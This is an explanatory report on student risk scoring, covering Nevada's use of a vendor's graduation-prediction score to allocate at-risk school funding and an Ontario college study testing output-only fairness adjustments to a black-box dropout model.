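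A 2023 law, SB 503, made the definition much narrower. According to the Nevada Department of Education, the definition had been based on lunch eligibility, and the law limited it to the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate". The Board may consider poverty when it decides which pupils those are, but doesn't have to.

The Board's measure is Infinite Campus's GRAD score, short for Graduation Related Analytic Data. It runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means a lower chance of graduating on time. Education Week (2024) reports that it weighs 75 factors, including test scores, household size, recorded misbehaviour and how often students and parents log in to check grades. The model compares these with the records of earlier students. A score can change daily, but funding depends only on the score on about 1 October. The Nevada Independent reported a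 cut-off of 72 and a count of about 63,000 at-risk students. The old measure would have counted about 247,000 in 2023–24, according to Citizen Portal's *Commission to review 'at-risk' definition* (2025), a machine-written summary of a public meeting.

Nevada adds 35% to base funding for each at-risk student. In the 2025 fiscal year, that was $3,294 on top of a base of $9,414. The state uses the previous year's count of at-risk students, which lets districts set budgets in advance.

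A student whose graduation score is in the lowest fifth doesn't always bring at-risk money, because one who is also learning English or in special education brings only the larger of the payments. Brown and Tonking (2026), in *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups*, count 95,477 eligible students for the 2026 fiscal year, of whom 50,970 brought at-risk money, for a total of $168.3 million.

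### Low-income students who are passing

Two students might both come from families that receive food aid. One has missed 30 days of school and failed mathematics. The other attends every day and gets decent grades, partly because she goes to a free after-school programme. Under the old rule, both brought in extra money. Under the new one, the second student's record resembles those of earlier students who graduated, so her score is above the cut-off and her district gets only the base amount for her. A student from a well-off family who stops attending can now bring in extra money.

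Tanner and colleagues compared the at-risk group with students who had direct certification, which means that they qualify for free lunches automatically because their families receive other public assistance. For a typical 1,000 Nevada students, their percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | At-risk by GRAD score | Not at-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family receives public assistance | 150 | 270 | 420 |
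| Family does not | 50 | 530 | 580 |

Three-quarters of the at-risk students come from the poorer group, but nearly two-thirds of the poorer group don't count as at-risk. The evaluation describes the overlap with lunch eligibility as almost total, because 96% of at-risk students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. But 82% of all Nevada students qualify, so choosing students at random would have produced an overlap of about 82%.

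The score marks 46% of Black students as at-risk, compared with 23% of Hispanic, 9% of White and 4% of Asian students. It marks 24% of boys, 17% of girls and just over half of children in foster care. In Wisconsin, a rate like the one for Black students drew complaints about false alarms. In Nevada, a low score brings a school money, so the more serious mistake is to miss a student who needs help.

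There are signs of that mistake in the test results. In English, 60% of at-risk students scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other students. But the other students are so numerous that 61% of everyone at the lowest level in English, and 62% in mathematics, had not counted as at-risk. Most of these students may well graduate, since a student can finish high school with weak reading, but it's hard to argue that they need no extra teaching.

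Tanner and colleagues take the overlap with poverty, foster care and low test scores as a sign that the model finds students who need support. They did not compare the scores with who later graduated, a test that Perdomo and colleagues ran in Wisconsin. When Tanner and colleagues claim that the score targets money more precisely, they assume that Infinite Campus's algorithm "accurately identifies a student's risk". They also did not compare error rates for richer and poorer students, so it isn't known whether the score underestimates the risk for either group.

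### Losing the money by improving

A school with 100 at-risk students receives about $329,000 a year for them. If it hires tutors, and 30 of those students rise above the cut-off by the next October while nobody else falls below it, the following year's funding drops by about $99,000. Yet those 30 may still need the tutors, and the other 70 certainly do. Funding based on family income doesn't have this effect, because a child's progress at school doesn't raise the family's income.

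The cut-off always marks the lowest fifth in the state, so a school loses money when its students improve faster than everyone else's, and that money goes to a school whose students have fallen relative to the rest of the state. If every student in Nevada improved equally, a fifth would still be classed as at-risk and no school would lose money.

Turnover among at-risk students is high. The number of students funded as at-risk fell only from 63,047 in 2022–23 to 60,793 the next year, but 47% of the first group were no longer included. Some had graduated or left the public schools, but the largest group, 16,984 students, lost at-risk status because of their scores, and 19,055 others gained it because of theirs. If Nevada had used direct certification, turnover would have been 28%, and only 12% would have left because their families' status changed.

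The extra money had about three months to raise the scores of the nearly 17,000 students. Schools began receiving money for students in the 2022–23 count in the summer of 2023, and the next count was that October. This timing doesn't fit the claim in Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* that they lost support just as it began to work. Some of the change is probably chance, because students picked for unusually low scores tend to score a little higher next time. The incentive problem is still real, and it will matter more the better the extra help works.

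Districts can't easily plan around these changes. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the count of at-risk students fell by 36% in one year, a loss of about $6 million. Under direct certification, it would have fallen by 7%. Brown and Tonking's figures imply that Washoe's count then rose by about 40% the year after. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and has more than 80% of the state's at-risk students, the count barely changed in the first year and then fell by about 10,000. Educate Nevada Now puts the resulting loss at $36 million.

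In *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches* (2026), Brown and Tonking ask whether any highly targeted definition of at-risk students would produce such swings, and whether students who move out of the at-risk group need continued support to keep their progress. Averaging two years of counts would reduce the swings but add about 10% to the number of students the state pays for, some of whom would have left or recovered.

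### What the evaluation found about results

WestEd's evaluation reports that the extra help Nevada gives to One-Star schools, the lowest rating on its five-star scale, is raising test scores. The researchers compared schools just below the One-Star threshold with schools just above it, the same method that Perdomo and colleagues used for students in Wisconsin. This help is separate from the at-risk money, but 39% of at-risk students attended One-Star schools in 2023–24, compared with 19% of other students.

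| Effect of a One-Star rating, in standard deviations | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| All students, statewide | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| All students, Clark County | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| At-risk students, Clark County | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The researchers couldn't distinguish the 0.09 or the 0.08 from zero, even accepting a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. The Clark County figures look implausibly large. Schools learned their ratings in late summer 2023, and students took the tests the following spring. An effect of 0.33 in less than a year is about ten times the average effect Jackson and Mackevicius found for an extra $1,000 per pupil in each of four years.

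At-risk students seem to have gained less than their classmates. Tanner and colleagues suggest that help for a whole school may suit at-risk students less well, or that these students were already getting support. The result doesn't show whether $3,294 per at-risk student helps, and the evaluators call for a fuller study of that question.

### The case for the score and the case against it

A payment for low-income students does little to target money in a state where 82% of students count as low-income. If Nevada spread its $168.3 million over the 247,000 students that the lunch measure would have counted, the payment would be about $680 per student instead of $3,301. That might pay for some supplies, but not much tutoring. The Commission on School Funding (2024) described the old measure as overly broad. Tanner and colleagues add that many foster children, for example, are doing fine, and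 that a score can identify those who are failing.

The score has uses that a lunch record doesn't. Education Week describes it as a number "like a credit score" and reports that districts in several states use it to choose students for special attention. Because it can change daily, it could alert staff to a student who stops attending in November. But in Nevada, a district gets the money for that student only the next year, and only if the score is still low the following October.

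Critics object first to the model's secrecy. It belongs to the company, and The Nevada Independent reported that schools can't tell how much each factor counts. In testimony to the Commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024) said that principals didn't understand the score, and that one principal had reported two students who were alike except for gender, only one of whom brought funding. That is weak evidence that the model uses gender, because two students seldom match on all 75 factors, and a principal wouldn't think to compare most of them. Baker and colleagues also list Infinite Campus among the companies that leave demographic data out of their risk models. But nobody outside the company can examine the model to find out, and a district that loses money can't check why.

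Experts from WestEd and another consultancy who advise the state share part of this concern. In the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025), they stress the need to balance precision with transparency and to avoid relying too much on opaque algorithms.

The other main objection is that the cut-off isn't based on how many students need help. Educate Nevada Now describes a homeless student who didn't qualify, and whom a principal had worked hard to keep on track. The group calls such students a "house of cards" because one bad event could undo their progress. It wants the state to use direct certification, which it says would cover 90,000 to 100,000 students. The true figure is probably higher, since the Commission on School Funding (2025) heard that about 140,000 students have direct certification. Paying the full $3,301 for each would cost about $462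 million, nearly three times what the state spends now. Dividing the present budget among them would provide about $1,200 per student.

### Predicted failure is not the same as need

In most of the earlier cases, the worry was that a model would lower its estimate of what a student could do because of family wealth. Nevada's score seems to give wealth much less weight than the old rule did, although WestEd lists economic stability among the score's inputs. This puts many poorer students at a disadvantage, because the old rule provided money on the basis of their poverty.

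A better model wouldn't fix this. A GRAD score that predicted every student's graduation perfectly would meet calibration, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but the low-income student in the after-school programme would still bring her district nothing, because she is going to graduate. These measures compare predictions with the recorded outcome, so they can't show that the state chose the wrong outcome to predict.

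One problem is that the model learned from earlier students, many of whom had tutors, counsellors or free meals, so it estimates how likely a student is to graduate with that sort of support rather than without it. A student whom a school has kept on track therefore looks like one who never needed the school's help.

Prevention also has to start before a child's record looks bad. Nevada lets districts spend at-risk money on free pre-kindergarten, reading centres and summer classes, which are meant to stop children from falling behind. Family income is available from the first day, but young children have few grades or test results for a model to use, and the Board's subcommittee on the at-risk definition worried about how to identify kindergartners.

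Whether the change hurts poorer students overall depends on what it is compared with. About three-quarters of at-risk students have direct certification, so if Nevada spent the same total on directly certified students alone, that group would get roughly a third more money. Within it, students at high risk would get less and the rest would get more. Someone who wants the money to prevent dropouts could reasonably prefer the present rule if the score works, but someone who wants it to make up for unequal support at home would not, however accurate the score became.

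A state could fund each purpose separately, or require both signs of need. The Board's subcommittee looked at combining direct certification with low test scores. The subcommittee's four models identified about 10% to 20% of 120,000 directly certified students, or 12,000 to 24,000, far fewer than the GRAD score identifies. Schools would find such a rule easier to understand, but it would leave out even more low-income students who are passing.

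### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The lowest-fifth rule still appears to be in force. In March 2024 the Commission on School Funding voted to remove it and let the State Board decide every two years how many students qualify, but the law didn't change. In 2025, SB 460 required the Commission to review the definition, according to the Commission's September 2025 minutes. The Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) shows that the rule was still in the statute in May 2026. The Commission may request only one bill, and removing the rule was one of four possible topics. Nevada's legislature next meets in regular session in February 2027.

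The GRAD score is easier to replace, because the statute leaves the choice of measure to the Board. The Board's subcommittee took no formal action in August 2025. According to the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), its at-risk working group was still waiting in April 2026 for data on what the money had achieved. At the same meeting, the Commission voted to base the payments on a current-year count, which would end the one-year delay but leave the cut-off unchanged. It also supports letting a student qualify for more than one payment, if the state finds extra money.

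That money may be hard to find. The Nevada Independent's *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (28 November 2026) describes districts cutting staff because falling enrolment has reduced their base funding, which is much larger than the at-risk payments.

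## Adjusting risk scores for international students at an Ontario college

Like Nevada's school districts, many colleges can't see how a private company's model scores their students. They buy early warning systems that give them a score for each student, but the contract usually bars them from changing the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what a college can do about group differences if it may adjust only the model's outputs. They used records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, where international students had completed their programmes more often than domestic students.

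### A college that can't open the model

The researchers used 15 years of records on 168,550 students in their first semester, of whom 97,599 were domestic and 70,951 international. Their model used 46 facts known at enrolment, such as earlier grades, programme, age and part of the postcode, to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed. Like the college, they counted withdrawal, academic failure and transfer to another institution as failure.

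The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's live system, so they built a stand-in of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up the adjustments, and tested on the remaining 42,138 records. Nobody has checked whether the stand-in gives individual students the same scores as the live system.

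Centennial College had more control over its model than the simulated college did. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) interviewed 33 people at Centennial, where the system went live in 2022–23. One data scientist had built it with DataRobot, a commercial tool that selects and trains models automatically. The data scientist couldn't adjust the algorithms but did choose the inputs, and the tool requires its user to set the outcome it predicts. The college could therefore stop counting a transfer to university as a failure, which adjusting a finished score cannot do. The college had no process for checking bias, and the data team wasn't doing it, although a director on the advising side trusted that it was.

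### Why struggling international students reach no list

The published error rates imply that about 84% of the international students in the test completed, compared with 66% of the domestic students. The stand-in model flagged 8% of international students and 24% of domestic ones. Among students who completed, it wrongly flagged 1.9% of the international group and 7.9% of the domestic group. Among those who didn't, it missed 56% of the international students and 44% of the domestic ones. Advisers contact the students on their lists, so more than half of the international students who didn't complete would not have heard from an adviser.

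At enrolment the model knows little about each student, so its estimate depends heavily on the group's past completion rate, as in Kelley's formula. International students have an 84% completion rate, so their odds of completing start at more than 5 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for domestic students. The warning signs in an international student's record therefore have to be nearly three times as strong as those in a domestic student's to push the estimate below 50%, the cutoff for a flag. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* warns that systems relying only on data from before enrolment may overlook students who need help.

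The researchers had earlier added artificial examples to the training data until successes and failures were equally common, which partly hid this history. The model trained on that mixture missed 41% of struggling international students and 37% of domestic ones. Calibrating the scores against real completion rates made them more accurate, but it also removed about 1,000 international students from the lists, and about 400 of them didn't complete their studies.

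The flags were about equally reliable for domestic and international students, since roughly four in five flagged students in each group didn't complete. The difference in flag rates mostly reflects different completion rates. Because far more domestic students failed to complete, the model missed more of them, about 3,650 compared with 1,550 international students. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* reports a similar pattern by race in the United States. Among students who hadn't earned a bachelor's degree within eight years, a model had given Asian students an average 68% chance of success and Hispanic students 32%.

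Student origin is a sensitive attribute by Baker and Hawn's test, but the college can't realistically delete it from the inputs. It trains separate models for international and domestic students because it keeps different admissions records for them, such as English test scores for international students and high-school grades for domestic ones. The researchers couldn't say whether international students did better because of how the college selects them, the support they get or something else. If domestic students transfer to universities more often, part of the gap comes from counting transfers as failures. International students don't do better everywhere. In a 2021 study of university dropout, foreign students underperformed more often, according to Student Voice's *Achieving algorithmic fairness in machine learning models of student performance*.

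Even at this one college, the result depends on how the flag works. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) copied the college's rule, which labels the lowest 23% of scores high risk and the next 27% medium risk. In records from 2011 to 2019, struggling international students were 1.12 times as likely as struggling domestic students to get the high-risk label. The September study found the reverse using later records, calibrated scores and a 50% cutoff, and it's unclear which of these differences matters most.

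### Six ways to adjust the output

The researchers tested six adjustments, several of which were simplified versions of published methods that need more access. They dropped a seventh because it handles only two groups and would have taken months to run on one comparison.

| Method | What it does | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for one cutoff for everyone | A mix of accuracy and statistical parity |
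| Decoupled classifiers | Converts the score with a separate small formula for each group | A mix of accuracy and small group gaps |
| Reject option | Relabels uncertain predictions (40% to 60%) as success for one group and failure for the others | Statistical parity |
| MBS (Modification with Bias Scores) | Flips the predictions that seem to owe most to group membership | A gap of at most 5 points on one fairness measure, with accuracy of at least 70% |
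| Bias Mitigation | Estimates how a different group label would change each prediction, then corrects the largest differences in one group | Several fairness measures at once |
| GBCP (group-balanced conformal prediction) | Sets each group's cutoff so that half of the group is predicted to succeed | Statistical parity |

The next table shows what each did to domestic (D) and international (I) students. The last two columns follow from the published error rates.

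| Method | False alarms, D | False alarms, I | Missed, D | Missed, I | All students flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.9% | 1.9% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 17.7% | 84.0% |
| GetFair | 5.2% | 1.9% | 49.9% | 56.4% | 15.5% | 83.8% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 7.9% | 1.9% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 17.7% | 84.0% |
| Reject option | 11.7% | 1.7% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 19.9% | 83.5% |
| MBS | 7.9% | 2.2% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 17.8% | 83.9% |
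| Bias Mitigation | 7.9% | 1.0% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 16.0% | 82.9% |
| GBCP | 37.1% | 50.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 64.3% |

GetFair lowered the cutoff, which took about 930 domestic students off the lists. This reduced false alarms among domestic students, but more of those who were struggling got no call. Decoupled classifiers changed nothing. MBS could get the gap between domestic and international students under 5 points only by predicting that every student would fail. The researchers therefore loosened the limit to 10 points, and MBS then changed 76 predictions.

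GBCP missed very few struggling students because it flagged more than half of all students. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, compared with about 35 under the unadjusted model. The researchers chose the 50% target. A college could use the same method to flag 18% of each group instead, which would keep the lists about as long as under the unadjusted model.

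### Two methods that took small groups to be disadvantaged

Reject option and Bias Mitigation both require a choice of which group to favour, and the researchers' versions favoured the smallest. Between domestic and international students, that was the international group, which already had the higher rate of predicted success.

With two groups, reject option is the same as setting a separate cutoff for each. International students needed a 40% predicted chance of success to count as likely to succeed, while domestic students needed 60%. The share of domestic students on the lists rose to 29%, above 25%, the researchers' estimate of the most that advisers can handle.

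Bias Mitigation did more harm. It changed 706 predictions, all from failure to success and all for international students, and about four in five of those students didn't complete. The method treats a prediction of success as the favourable result, as approval would be for a loan applicant. But at a college where advisers call students who are predicted to fail, changing a prediction to success takes away a student's chance of a call.

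The published methods don't use group size to define the privileged or deprived group. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, identify the privileged group from the social setting, such as white defendants in American criminal justice. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, define the deprived group by the sensitive attribute and measure discrimination as the gap in favourable outcomes.

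When the researchers reran both methods to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, Bias Mitigation changed nothing. They attribute this to the method being designed to correct scores for a minority, but the order of a subtraction may be a simpler explanation. Lohia and colleagues take the score a student would get as a member of the privileged group and subtract the student's present score, so a high result means that the student's group lowers their score. The Ontario paper describes the subtraction the other way round. If the code did the same, the highest results would go mostly to international students, whose status raises their scores, and the method would find no domestic students to correct.

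The rerun of reject option worked much better, though it gets little attention in the paper. It missed 49.9% of the domestic students it should have flagged and 46.2% of the international students. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of the domestic students it should not have flagged and 4.3% of the international students. Accuracy was 83.6%, and the lists of flagged students were slightly shorter than before any adjustment.

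This near-equality meant that the lists included fewer students who didn't complete. About 930 domestic students came off, 55% of whom didn't complete, and about 620 international students went on, 45% of whom didn't complete. A college that wants to reach as many struggling students as possible with limited staff should keep the original order, but one that thinks a struggling student's chance of a call shouldn't depend on origin might accept the swap.

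### What happened to very small groups

In the college's data, one "unknown" category covered non-binary students, students who declined to give their gender and students with missing data. Of the 42 students from this category in the test, 18 completed. Before any adjustment, the model wrongly flagged 6 of those 18 as at risk (33%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 57%), compared with 3.4% of women and 6.9% of men who completed.

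Reject option favoured this group because it was the smallest. Four students came off the lists, one who went on to complete and three who didn't. Bias Mitigation changed no predictions by gender. Decoupled classifiers didn't help the group either, and the researchers' version predicts by default that every student in a group of fewer than 20 will fail.

MBS eliminated false alarms in the unknown group by predicting success for almost everyone. It changed 4,842 predictions, and the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Accuracy fell to 79.3%. The gap in false alarms between women and men was already within the 5-point limit, so the few students in the unknown category most likely caused these changes. A college could avoid this problem by leaving groups this small out of the automatic adjustment and having an adviser contact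 each of those students.

A small group can also exist only because data are missing. The smallest age group was the 778 students with no recorded age, so Bias Mitigation favoured them, and the share of struggling students it missed in that group rose from 37% to 67%.

### How well "fairness theatre" fits

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the figures on a college's dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. MBS applied to gender is a good example, because a dashboard would show nearly equal false alarm rates for women and men even though most struggling students of both sexes had dropped off the lists. GBCP also fits if the dashboard shows only statistical parity.

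The other methods fit less well. Decoupled classifiers did not change the dashboard, and the two methods that favoured international students widened the gap in predicted success, which would be visible on a dashboard. The rerun of reject option narrowed that gap and brought both error rates close together, so a college could make useful adjustments, at least for origin, using only the model's outputs.

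Other research also suggests that adjusting a model's outputs can work well. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data. Setting a separate cutoff for each group on the most accurate model's scores matched or beat every other method they tried, including those that change the training. The Ontario researchers did not test cutoffs chosen to equalise error rates. If a college wants only equal error rates, its lack of access to the model may matter less than they suggest. Access matters more for deciding what counts as failure and which facts the model uses.

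The evidence comes from one college, and the researchers didn't observe any college using these adjustments or showing the results to anyone. They expect the general patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact error rates. The records end in 2023, and Canada capped student visas in 2024, so today's international students may differ from those in the data. The data also don't include family wealth. The researchers couldn't test for bias by how students paid, or by whether they were the first in their family to attend college, which the college had recorded for only 47% of them.

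The study also has no data on advising. Some students in the records had probably received help, which would have changed who completed, and nobody knows whether a call from an adviser would have kept the missed students enrolled. HEQCO's *Using Predictive Modeling to Drive Early Alert and Intrusive Advising* describes a project at Mohawk College, also in Ontario, that set out to develop an advising programme and test it against a model's risk categories. If advisers' calls do not help, it matters much less which students the lists leave out.
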